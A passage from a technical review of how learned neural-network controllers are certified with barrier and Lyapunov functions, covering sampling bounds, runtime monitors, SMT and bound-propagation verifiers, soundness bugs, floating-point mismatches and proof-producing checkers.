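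Some methods obtain a guarantee from the training samples. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) learns barrier functions from sampled paths and, during training, computes a *compression set*, a subset of the samples that is enough to reproduce the result. The remaining samples act somewhat like fresh ones. Suppose a method guarantees that 10 of 10,000 samples are enough to reproduce the certificate, and the certificate holds on the other 9,990. By a standard counting argument, it fails on at most about 0.8% of new samples, with 95% confidence. This bound is far weaker than the 0.03% from a separate test, but it requires no extra data.

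More training data should also help in the long run. Dawson and colleagues cite a proof by Boffi and others that the volume of violations shrinks to zero as the training set grows. The proof covers only systems already known to be stable, so it does not apply when training must also find the controller.

A bound on the share of states that violate the certificate's conditions also doesn't show whether the system visits those states. Violations in a remote corner of the domain may never matter, but violations near the target could. In six dimensions, a box around the target that is one fifth as wide as the domain fills just 0.0064% of the space, yet every path that reaches the target ends inside it. Uniform sampling would barely test the states where the system spends most of its time.

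Testing whole runs addresses this if the starting states and disturbances resemble those in real use, but showing that failures are rare takes many runs. Jin and colleagues plotted five simulated runs of a cart balancing a pole under their final controller, and all five were safe. Even if the starting states were random, five safe runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%.

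### Do sampled certificates work in practice?

Supporters of these methods can point to robots that work. Dawson and colleagues trained a barrier function and a Lyapunov function for a wheeled robot in one randomly generated environment. The robot then navigated new environments, and in a laboratory test it avoided an obstacle that someone threw in front of it. Their survey also cites precise drone flight through turbulence from other propellers. They add that a certificate that has not been exhaustively checked can still help train the controller and monitor the system while it runs.

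The demonstrations are good evidence that the controllers cope with conditions like those tested, but weaker evidence that the certificates are true, because a controller can work well even if its certificate is false.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on a small scale in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*. They used a published method to train 24 neural-network barrier functions for four systems with two to six state variables, then checked each function over its whole boundary. Seven of the 24 (29%) were false, because the system could cross the boundary meant to contain it. Six of the 13 networks with two hidden layers failed, as did one of the 11 with one hidden layer.

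All four systems were safe, even though the seven functions were false certificates. Paths from the permitted starting states either decay to the origin or settle on a circle of radius 1, and the nearest unsafe state is more than 3 units from the origin. Simulations of the systems would therefore have revealed nothing wrong. Ren and colleagues do not report final training losses, so some of the seven may have failed the training test as well. They also report only how many certificates fail, not the share of states at which each one fails.

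In the comparison by Ledesma Martin and Pauli, training also often settled on pairs that still contained violations, and the solver repeatedly rejected them. A loss that covers whole sets of states can avoid this. Kranzlmüller and colleagues used such a loss and obtained a valid barrier function from all ten random starts on each of their benchmarks.

### Monitoring the certificate during use

A monitor tests the certificate only at states the system visits. For a Lyapunov function V, it can check whether V keeps falling and switch the system to a fail-safe mode if V rises. Under random disturbances, a rise does not necessarily mean the certificate is false, because V needs to fall or stay level only on average.

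*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor for this case. The barrier function B is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a system that starts at x₀ stays safe for ever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀).

The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. At each step it multiplies the score by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ is a sensitivity chosen before that change is known. The score must never become negative, which limits how large λ can be. If the certificate is valid, the score does not grow on average, and an alarm that sounds when the score reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm per run. If B rises by 0.05 at every step and λ is 10, each step multiplies the score by 1.5, and the alarm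 sounds on the eighth step.

By then B has already risen by 0.4, so the alarm may come too late to prevent harm. Cao and colleagues stress that the alarm is evidence against the certificate and does not predict that the system will enter an unsafe state. In a test on a robot policy that takes images and language as input, monitoring combined with a preset intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs and added an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

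The monitor would not catch a flat certificate, where B equals 1 everywhere, because B never changes and so never triggers the alarm. Such a certificate meets all three conditions for any system, but the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 1 − 1 = 0.

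## What does a formal verifier check that training does not?

A certificate's conditions must hold at every state, but training uses only a sample of states. A formal verifier searches a whole region for a state where a condition fails, rather than checking states one by one. If it proves that the region contains no such state, the condition holds throughout the region.

### Negating the condition

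Chang and colleagues write this search as one formula. It is true at a state x if

‖x‖² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0).

The bracket negates the Lyapunov conditions. Both conditions have to hold, so the bracket is true if either one is violated. The first part excludes a tiny ball around the target, where V and dV/dt approach zero and rounding errors could hide their signs.

The toy system of the earlier sections, dx/dt = x + u with u = −kx and V = ax², shows what the solver does with this formula. Let the region run from −1 to 1 and let ε = 0.0001, so that the ball has a radius of 0.01. The successful training run ended with a = 0.816 and k = 1.048. The query is then whether any x satisfies

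0.0001 ≤ x² ≤ 1 and (0.816x² ≤ 0 or −0.078x² ≥ 0).

Either inequality in the bracket requires x = 0, which the first part rules out. The solver therefore returns *unsat* (unsatisfiable), which proves that both conditions hold outside the ball.

The failed run ended with a = 0, k = −1.98 and a perfect training loss. V and dV/dt are now zero everywhere, and the query becomes

0.0001 ≤ x² ≤ 1 and (0 ≤ 0 or 0 ≥ 0).

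Every state outside the ball satisfies the query, so the solver returns *sat* with a counterexample, perhaps x = 0.5. Unlike the loss, the query counts a value of exactly zero as a violation.

In both cases the answer is obvious by eye. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, give an example where it is not. The function

g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 1.5

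is a neural network with two hidden units. Asked for an x ≥ 0 where g is negative, a solver returns unsat. The lowest value of g on that range is about 0.18, at x = 0. If the range starts at −1 instead, the answer changes to sat, because g(−0.2) is about −0.02.

### What the answers mean

| Answer | What it establishes | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | No state in the region violates the condition | Accept the condition as proved |
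| sat | The returned state violates the condition | Add the state to the training sample |
| delta-sat | The returned state violates a slightly stricter condition | Test that state directly, or reduce the tolerance |
| timeout | Nothing | Allow more time, shrink the region or retrain |

The possible answers depend on the solver. According to Edwards and colleagues, Z3 handles polynomials, while functions such as tanh or sine need a solver such as dReal. No algorithm can decide every formula that contains sines exactly, so dReal works with a small tolerance δ that the user chooses. It is *delta-complete*, which means it always correctly answers either that the original formula has no solution (unsat) or that a version loosened by δ has one (delta-sat).

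The tolerance affects only the second answer. For each box of states, dReal calculates ranges guaranteed to contain the values of V and dV/dt, and it discards the box only if those ranges exclude every solution. It returns unsat once it has discarded all the boxes, since none of them can contain a solution. If a box survives, the tolerance determines when dReal may stop splitting and report a possible violation.

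A delta-sat answer can therefore be a false alarm. In the query for the valid pair, a tolerance of 0.001 loosens the last inequality to −0.078x² ≥ −0.001, which holds for any x up to about 0.11. The solver may then return x = 0.05, even though V falls there. With δ = 0.000001, even the loosened query has no solution outside the ball, so the solver has to return unsat. Chang and colleagues choose δ much smaller than ε for this reason. They also note that false alarms are harmless during training, since they only add states to the sample.

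Because the solver's check leaves out the ball around the target, it shows that paths come very close to the target but not that they settle there. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) covers the ball with a separate argument and uses dReal for the rest of the region. The motion is almost linear near the target, and the argument bounds the nonlinear remainder. For dx/dt = −x + x³ and V = x², for example, dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴. Within 0.01 of the target at x = 0, the second term is at most 0.0002x², which is too small to cancel the first, so V keeps decreasing towards zero and the path settles at the target.

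### Cutting the region into pieces

A verifier can cover infinitely many states because it bounds a function over a whole piece of the region. For example, the lowest value of f(x) = x² − x + 0.3 for x between 0 and 1 is 0.05, at x = 0.5, so the function is positive throughout that range.

*Interval arithmetic*, the simplest way to prove this, finds the range of each term separately. x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so f is at least 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7. This bound is correct but useless, because it combines the value of x² at x = 0 with the value of −x at x = 1. The mismatch is smaller on a short piece. For a piece that starts at l and has width w, the bound is l² − (l + w) + 0.3, which is f(l) − w.

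| Equal pieces | Lowest bound on any piece | Is f proved positive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | No |
| 4 | −0.2 | No |
| 8 | −0.075 | No |
| 16 | −0.0125 | No |
| 32 | 0.019 | Yes |

*Branch-and-bound* saves work by splitting only the pieces whose bound is still too low. If it halves each such piece, it needs 15 pieces to cover the range instead of 32, and calculates 29 bounds in total. The smallest pieces are near x = 0.5, where f is closest to zero. If f reached zero, no amount of splitting would prove it positive, which is another reason to leave out the ball around the target.

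Verification, like sampling, gets harder as the number of state variables grows. In six dimensions, a grid with 32 cells along each side has about a billion cells (32⁶). Splitting only selected cells reduces the number, but a certificate that only narrowly satisfies its conditions over a large region still needs tiny cells throughout that region.

Tighter bounds help more than faster splitting. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also bounds the function's second derivative, which takes slightly more computation per piece. For f, such a bound uses the value and slope at the middle of each piece and the fastest rate at which the slope can change. Four pieces are then enough, and a six-dimensional grid with four cells per side has only 4,096 cells.

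### Bounding a neural network with straight lines

A straight line does even better on this example. The curve x² never falls below its tangent at x = 0.5, which is x − 0.25. Putting the tangent in place of x² gives

f(x) ≥ (x − 0.25) − x + 0.3 = 0.05,

and a single piece proves the result. The two x terms cancel, which they could not do once interval arithmetic had replaced each with a range. The choice of line matters, though. The tangent at x = 0 is flat, and using it brings back the bound of −0.7.

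α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for neural networks, applies this idea to every unit of a network. Li and colleagues describe how it finds a lower bound over a box of states:

1. It works out the range of inputs that each unit can receive.
2. It encloses each nonlinear unit between two lines. A *ReLU* unit, for instance, outputs max(0, z). If its input z lies between −1 and 1, the output is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least αz, for any α from 0 to 1.
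3. It works backwards from the network's output, using a unit's lower line where its weight is positive and its upper line where the weight is negative.
4. It ends with a linear function of the state that lies below the network throughout the box. The lowest value of a linear function over a box is at a corner, so it is easy to calculate.

One backward pass takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient. If the bound is too loose, the verifier can adjust values such as α to find better lines, or split the box and repeat. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

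In a control problem, the verifier must bound an expression that combines the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate V, as well as the slope of V in continuous time. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* extended α,β-CROWN to handle such slopes. On the systems it verified, the extended verifier was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. Li and colleagues now offer an interface that accepts queries written for dReal.

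The full procedure starts with a quick search for a counterexample, then computes bounds once over the whole region. It uses branch-and-bound only if neither step gives an answer. The result can be "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that time ran out, and it is not evidence for the certificate.

ReLU networks allow a different approach, because they are made up of finitely many linear pieces. A network with n units can have as many as 2ⁿ pieces, but a barrier function has to block the system only at its boundary, so only the pieces that the boundary crosses need checking. Ren and colleagues find one such piece, move from neighbour to neighbour, and check in each that the system never moves outwards across the boundary. Their condition is exact, so a failure proves that the certificate is false. With earlier methods for these networks, a failure could mean either a false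 certificate or a loose bound. *Hyperlyve* brings exact checking to Lyapunov functions, using parallel enumeration for deep ReLU networks.

### Faster checks for barrier functions

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues measured how much linear bounds improve on dReal for identical networks in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). They verified barrier functions with smooth tanh units, dividing the state space into triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. For each piece, they tried to prove that the barrier conditions held, then that they were violated. If neither proof succeeded, they split the piece along its longest edge. They used an ordinary desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card.

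| Units in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | No comparison |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | No comparison |

On the two tasks that dReal finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. In the table, network size is a poor guide to the difficulty of the proof. Four of the networks have two layers of 64 units, yet their proofs needed anywhere from about 1,400 to 3 million regions. The largest network needed only 9,142. The difficulty also depends on the system being controlled and on how narrowly the barrier function meets its conditions. All six barrier functions were valid, so the results show how quickly the method verifies valid functions,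 but not how quickly it would detect invalid ones.

### Training first, verifying afterwards

The loop between learner and falsifier that Chang and colleagues used is an instance of a general method called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS). During training, a fast search that sometimes misses violations can still supply useful counterexamples, as long as a sound verifier does the final, exhaustive check.

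Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. They searched for counterexamples with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), starting from random states and following the gradient towards larger violations while staying inside a fixed region. PGD can get stuck on a small violation and miss a larger one, but it produces large batches of counterexamples with little compute. They trained on these counterexamples, starting with a small region and gradually enlarging it, and ran the verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training.

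They also changed the condition to be proved. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box, then looked for the largest level set of V that fitted inside. But some states in the box may lie outside the region of attraction, and V need not fall there. For a system that moves in discrete steps, Yang and colleagues instead require that every state x in the box satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by a fixed fraction and the next state is still in the box.

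The level ρ marks the edge of the claimed region. States where V is above ρ need no further check, and states where V is below ρ can never leave the region. In the paper's example, a point in a square moves one tenth of the way to the centre at each step, and V is its squared distance from the centre. If the square is 2 units wide, the older method certifies only the largest circle inside it, with an area of 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole square, with an area of 4.

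The new condition made the harder tasks possible. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, training converged with the new condition. When V had to fall throughout the box, PGD kept finding counterexamples and training never produced anything to verify.

Other controllers received only part of the state. One drone measured distances along six lidar rays, and a third network estimated the rest of its state. The proof also had to cover errors in that estimate, which brought the number of dimensions to eight.

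| Task | Verification time |
|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state known | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 39 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle known | 94 s |
| Drone, full state known | 1.1 hours |
| Drone with lidar | 8.9 hours |

Yang and colleagues call eight dimensions moderate, but a camera image would have thousands. They also tested their verifier on networks from an earlier method that used *mixed-integer programming*, an exact technique that needs the equations of motion in piecewise linear form. The older verifier was slightly faster on a pendulum, taking 7.8 seconds while theirs took 11.3. On an aircraft with six state variables, the older verifier took 1,935 seconds and theirs took 217, though both figures leave out some regions that the older verifier had failed to check.

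### Verifying inside the training loop

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, kept an exact verifier in the loop. The task was to dock one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. The craft had to reach a small square around its target and obey a speed limit that became stricter as it approached. In 4,000 simulated runs, a controller with two layers of 32 units, trained by reinforcement learning alone, docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of the runs.

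Mandal and colleagues' certificate V combines the two kinds of guarantee. Its value is at most 1 at every starting state, exceeds 1 at every unsafe state, and falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until the craft docks. The verifier, Marabou, must prove each of these conditions, called *proof obligations*, before anyone accepts the certificate. When Marabou found a counterexample, the researchers added it and nearby states to the sample, so that training would correct the whole neighbourhood.

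The first experiments used five square starting regions, the smallest reaching 1 metre either side of the target and the largest 5 metres. Each region had five runs with a 12-hour limit. Only one of the 25 runs produced a verified certificate, for the smallest square.

Two changes helped. In the first, *filtering*, a few lines of ordinary code handle the easy parts of the certificate instead of the network. The code recognises docked and unsafe states and assigns them fixed values of −10 and 1.2, respectively. The condition on unsafe states then holds by construction, so it no longer needs to be proved, and the network has to learn values only for the remaining states. With filtering, training succeeded for squares extending up to 3 metres either side, but not for 4 or 5.

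The second change, *composition*, divides the journey into stages, each with its own controller and certificate. The first controller brings the craft from a small square to the dock. The next brings it from a larger square to states that the first certificate already covers, and so on outwards. A simple rule switches from one controller to the next. Five stages covered a square reaching 11 metres either side of the target, and took a little over nine hours to train and verify.

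These proofs cover small networks, with two layers of 20 units in each controller and two layers of 30 in each certificate. They also put almost no limit on how long docking takes, because V has to fall by only 0.0000001 per step, so a drop of 1 could take ten million steps. In simulation, networks of similar size docked in about 50 or 60 steps.

### Before, during or after?

Running an exact verifier inside the training loop finds violations that a gradient search might miss, and training ends with a proof. But every round has to wait for the verifier, which keeps the networks small. Verifying only at the end allows larger networks and more training, but developers may discover late that they can't get a proof. With either approach, a poor starting point can make counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them, as *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via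 Zubov Sampling* found.

Even a network with no counterexamples may be slow to verify. Training on individual states reduces violations at those states, but it does nothing to tighten the bounds that the verifier computes over boxes of states. The certified training of Shi and Li, described earlier, reduces this problem by using the verifier's bounds as the loss. They also reuse the boxes from training in the final verification, so it does not have to start again from the whole region.

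For the drone whose full state is known, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and the certified region grew 16-fold. For the drone with lidar, verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and the certified region grew 164-fold. Verification was faster because training produced different controllers and certificates that are easier to verify, not because the verifier became faster at proving the same thing.

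### Does training against a verifier weaken it?

A sound verifier's "unsat" result remains valid even when the designer has optimised against the verifier. Optimising against a test usually makes it less informative, as in the earlier case of a designer who tries twenty bad certificates on random samples. But "unsat" covers every state in the region, so it is as reliable for the twentieth candidate as for the first, however the designer found that candidate. This is still true when the designer uses the verifier's bounds as a loss. In the work of Shi and Li, a few boxes may still be unproved when training ends, so the guarantee comes from the final run of α,β-CROWN and not from the loss.

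The argument depends on the verifier being sound, so it doesn't extend to PGD, which can miss violations. Once training has removed every violation that PGD could find, another PGD search will probably find none, even if many remain. A bug in the verifier would cause a similar problem, since training could settle on a certificate that passes only because of the bug.

Training can also satisfy a sound verifier with a claim that is true but worthless. Shi and Li warn that the condition used by Yang and colleagues holds trivially if V is so large that almost no state lies below ρ. The toy system shows how far this can go. Take the bad controller from the failed run, with k = −1.98, which drives the state away from its target. Let ρ = 1 and V = 10,000x². Adapted to continuous time, the query looks for a state with

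x² ≥ 0.0001, V(x) < 1 and dV/dt ≥ 0.

Outside the ball, V is at least 1, so no state meets the first two requirements together, and the solver correctly returns unsat. But the claimed region of attraction is the inside of the ball, which the query leaves out, and the controller is unstable there too.

Shi and Li add a term to the loss that rewards a larger region, and Yang and colleagues reward the inclusion of particular states. Both make an empty claim less likely but still possible, since training can give up some of these rewards to improve other terms in the loss. Edwards and colleagues offer a stricter remedy. They distinguish an ordinary Lyapunov function, which proves that some region of attraction exists, from a certificate that a given set of starting states lies inside one. If the designer fixes that set before training and requires a proof that the region contains it, the certificate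 fails when the region shrinks too far to contain the whole set.

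## What can still be wrong after the verifier says yes?

When a sound verifier returns "unsat", no state satisfies the query it received. People usually want to conclude more than this, that a real machine running the software will settle at its target or stay safe. That conclusion can be wrong if the query checked less than the definition of a certificate requires, if the proved condition does not imply the claim, or if the software computes something different from the functions in the proof. The verifier may also have a bug, in which case some state may satisfy the query despite the "unsat" result.

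### Loosened conditions

Many verifier queries leave out a ball around the target. Chang and colleagues argue that states inside the ball correspond to disturbances too small to matter physically. Their final checks used ε = 0.04 for the pendulum and ε = 0.01 for the other three tasks, giving radii of 0.2 and 0.1. For the two-link robot, the whole verified region had a radius of only 0.5.

A path that enters the ball may leave it again. V always decreases outside the ball, so after the path leaves, V cannot exceed its maximum inside the ball. For V = x² + 100y² and a ball of radius 0.1, that maximum is 1, and the states with V ≤ 1 extend to x = ±1. The proof therefore shows only that the system stays within a neighbourhood ten times as wide as the ball, and only if that neighbourhood lies inside the checked region. A separate argument for the states near the target, like the one by Bechihi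 and Kapnopoulos, supplies the missing part of the proof.

Some tools replace functions such as sine with polynomials, which more solvers can handle. Suppose a system follows dx/dt = −sin x, and someone replaces sin x with x, which is accurate near zero. With V = x², the simplified system has dV/dt = −2x², so the certificate passes everywhere. But in the real system, dV/dt is about +2.5 at x = 3.5, and a path that starts there moves away from zero and settles at 2π. The replacement is harmless only if the proof also bounds the error it introduces.

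Counting delta-sat as a success is worse, because dReal returns delta-sat both for a true certificate that narrowly misses the stricter test and for one that is plainly false. Under that rule, a certificate that is zero everywhere would pass.

For two of the four benchmarks in the 2019 paper, the aircraft and the two-link robot, "unsat" proves only the slightly relaxed conditions mentioned earlier. These are the benchmarks with more than two state variables, and Yang and colleagues mention reports of errors and reproducibility problems when the method is applied to systems of that size.

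A query can also omit states by accident. Yang and colleagues found such a mistake in the older mixed-integer verifier they compared with their own. For the aircraft with six state variables, the verifier was supposed to skip only states in which every coordinate was smaller than 0.1 in magnitude. The code checked the smallest coordinate instead of the largest, so it skipped every state in which any coordinate was that small, including all those with the aircraft nearly level. In a box from −1 to 1 in each direction, the intended gap is a millionth of the volume, but the actual gap was 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). With the corrected code, Yang and colleagues could not get the tool to finish training on the aircraft.

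### How many certificates survive the exact conditions?

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, measured how much the loosening matters. In their own system, a language model proposes certificates, and SMT solvers or the proof assistant Lean check them. For comparison, they ran five earlier tools on the 51 benchmark systems that at least one of those tools could handle. They counted the certificates that passed each tool's own conditions, then rechecked them under the exact conditions.

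| Tool | Systems it could handle | Verified under its own conditions | Still verified under exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial certificates checked by Z3 | 8 | 0 | – |
| FOSSIL 2.0 (neural certificates, SMT solver) | 49 | 8 | 5 |
| Neural barrier functions with linear bounds | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Formulas found by reinforcement learning, checked by dReal | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| SynNLF (polynomials checked by numerical optimisation) | 8 | 7 | 3 |
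| At least one tool | 51 | 19 | 11 |

Four of the eight losses ended in delta-sat, three from FOSSIL 2.0 and one from the reinforcement-learning tool. FOSSIL's published example excludes a ball of radius 0.01, and the reinforcement-learning tool excludes one of radius about 0.05. The other four losses were SynNLF certificates that failed the strict recheck. SynNLF relies on an optimiser that works with rounded numbers, and its released checker also shifts the condition on dV/dt by 0.0005.

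The recheck shows that 42% of the successes lacked a proof of the exact claim, but it does not show that the eight certificates are false. Once the query includes the ball, the check can return delta-sat even for a true Lyapunov function, because V is close to zero near the target and the loosened condition V(x) ≤ δ has solutions there for any δ. Cao, Song and colleagues also treat inconclusive results from numerical optimisation as failures. The sample is small, and one tool accounts for half of the losses.

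### A true inequality that does not prove the claim

A proof can be exact and still establish the wrong condition. Yang and colleagues set out to improve on older methods for discrete-time systems, which proved that V decreases throughout a box. Those methods then took the region of attraction to be every state in the box where V is below its minimum on the boundary.

This reasoning works in continuous time, because a path from the claimed region cannot reach the edge without V rising. But a system that moves in steps can jump over the edge. Let the box be [−1, 1] and let V(x) = x² inside it. The lowest value on the edge is 1, so the claimed region is every state strictly between −1 and 1. Suppose the system goes from 0.5 to 3 in one step, and V(3) = 0.01. V has fallen from 0.25 to 0.01, as the condition requires, but the system has left the box. Nobody has checked what it does at 3, and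 the next step may take it further away.

Yang and colleagues therefore object that the claimed region may not be *invariant*, because a system that starts inside it may leave. They repair the method with the added condition from the previous section, which requires that from every state in the claimed region, the next state is also in the box. Because V also falls, the next state is in the claimed region too, and so is every later one. The jump from 0.5 to 3 violates the added condition, so a verifier would reject the certificate.

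Yang and colleagues include the 2019 method in their criticism, but that method treats time as continuous, so its paths cannot jump over the edge. In discrete time, the jump also requires V to be low somewhere outside the box. An ordinary network can take any value outside the box, because training never penalises its values there. The PLNet described earlier, with μ = 0.5, keeps V above 0.125x² everywhere. V(3) would be at least 1.1, so the jump from 0.5 would raise V and violate the original condition.

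Chang and colleagues report that a sum-of-squares certificate for the pendulum passed the solver's full check, yet many simulated paths that started inside its claimed region of attraction escaped. The paper gives no cause, but a region drawn larger than the set of checked states could explain this.

Whether a set of conditions implies a claim does not depend on the controller, so the implication needs to be proved only once. Cao, Song and colleagues wrote such a proof in Lean for each type of certificate they use. Lean's *proof kernel*, a small trusted program, checked every step.

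### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most proofs treat a network's weights and outputs as real numbers. Computers usually store them in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so results depend on the precision and the order of the calculation. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right and to 1 if it subtracts first. Working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and to 1, the correct answer, in double precision.

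Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish *theoretical soundness*, which applies to a network computed in exact real arithmetic, from *practical soundness*, which applies to the network as it runs. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, and their experiments confirm this for several leading verifiers. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because it only describes the real-number network more accurately. Parallel hardware may also add numbers in a different order on each run, so the same input can produce different outputs.

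Rounding errors in an ordinary controller are usually tiny, and a proof with a margin can absorb them if someone bounds their effect. But training does not create a large margin by itself, because a loss built from max(0, z) stops falling once each condition is barely met. In the spacecraft task of Mandal and colleagues, the drop in V required at each step is about the size of the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1, so rounding in the controller could cancel all of it.

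The running network can differ from the verified one in other ways. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier normally receives a copy of the network, exported from the program that trained it. Some exporters record only the operations that the program performed in one run, so the copy lacks any branches that the program would take on other inputs. The copy may also pad an image differently or leave out a step that prepares the data. The proof is then valid for the copy but may not hold for the original network, which is the one the machine runs.

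### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Bugs in verifiers are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to the hardest problems. In the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, Marabou reported proofs for an entire set of problems about image classifiers. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

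Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong search methods fail to find. Because the counterexamples are known to exist, a verifier that reports a proof for any of these cases must have a bug. Three of the four verifiers they tested gave false proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave up to 10, depending on their settings. The 2024 version of Marabou and the fourth verifier, PyRAT, gave none.

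α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared the same bug because they use the same library to compute bounds. The library made a false assumption about how certain image-processing layers, called average-pooling layers, move across an image. Agreement between the two verifiers would therefore have been poor evidence that either was right. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. It does not undermine the controllers that Yang and colleagues verified with α,β-CROWN, since those networks have no pooling layers. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside optimisation program.

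Such tests can reveal a bug but cannot prove that none remain, so anyone who relies on them still has to trust the whole verifier. A tool could also pass them by never reporting a proof. Zhou, Shen and colleagues mixed in ordinary problems so that developers could not assume that every problem had a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a competition version in which every problem has a counterexample.

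*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the tool is at least 94% sure. But a false proof loses no points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, bases its "unsat" answers on sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes them as unsound. A team at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to create the second-place entrant, vibecheck, in two months. A trained model can now write the verifier as well as the controller and the certificate, which makes it more important to check the verifier independently.

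Rounding also complicates the scoring. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a problem's constraints by a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property while another refuted a loosened version of it, and both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the constraints exactly. If the network's output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the software that computes the output.

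### Verifiers that output proofs

Users need not trust a verifier's search if each "unsat" comes with a proof that a simpler program can check, as in the certifying algorithms described earlier. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou. To verify a ReLU network, Marabou splits the problem into cases according to whether particular units output zero. In each case it looks for a contradiction among linear inequalities. For example, x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 1 cannot all be true, because adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 2. By the Farkas lemma, any set of linear inequalities with no solution produces such a contradiction when the inequalities are multiplied by suitable numbers and added. The proof records the cases and the multipliers, so the checker mostly has to multiply and add.

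On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, producing these proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average. Checking a proof was usually much faster than the original search.

Users still have to trust the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect the check as well. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) rebuilds the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves that the checker's method is correct. Users must still trust Imandra, the statement of the property and the file that describes the network. A checked proof covers only the network described in that file, and the deployed software could still differ from it.

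The larger problem is that few verifiers can produce proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) counts only a handful of attempts at proof production and tries to shrink the proofs so that the approach can handle larger problems. For tools that save time by first simplifying the network, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a proof in two parts. One part shows that the simplified network has the property. The other shows that the simplified network allows for everything the original can do, which is needed to conclude that the original has the property too.

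### Verifying the arithmetic as well

Proof checkers make the verifier's answer more reliable, but the running network can still differ from the verified one. Changing how the network computes can narrow that gap. In *fixed-point* arithmetic, every number is a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 0.001. Addition is then exact and gives the same result in any order, as long as no total exceeds the largest number the format can store. Multiplication still needs rounding, but each error is at most half a step. If a unit adds up 100 rounded products, the total error is at most 0.05 in any order. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point networks as a possible route to practical soundness, because a verifier can include such a bound in its proof.

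The drawback is a coarser network. Its designer has to choose a step small enough for good control and a range large enough to avoid overflow, and the certificate has to hold with the rounding errors included. Users still have to trust the processor and the compiler that translates the code for it.

TorchLean keeps floating point and instead defines the network inside Lean. Lean runs, differentiates and verifies the same definition, so there is no separate exported copy to trust. The definition can use real numbers for mathematical proofs, intervals for bounds, or a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Outside programs may search for bounds, but Lean accepts their results only after checking them against the definition.

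These checks are slow. On 30 problems about recognising handwritten digits, an outside program reported proofs for 13 in about 8 seconds, while TorchLean's own method confirmed 6 in about 14 seconds. One round of refining a controller and its Lyapunov function took about 1,212 seconds with the bit-by-bit model, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. TorchLean then computed an upper bound of about 0.187 on the loss over a small box of states, which was too high to rule out violations in the box.

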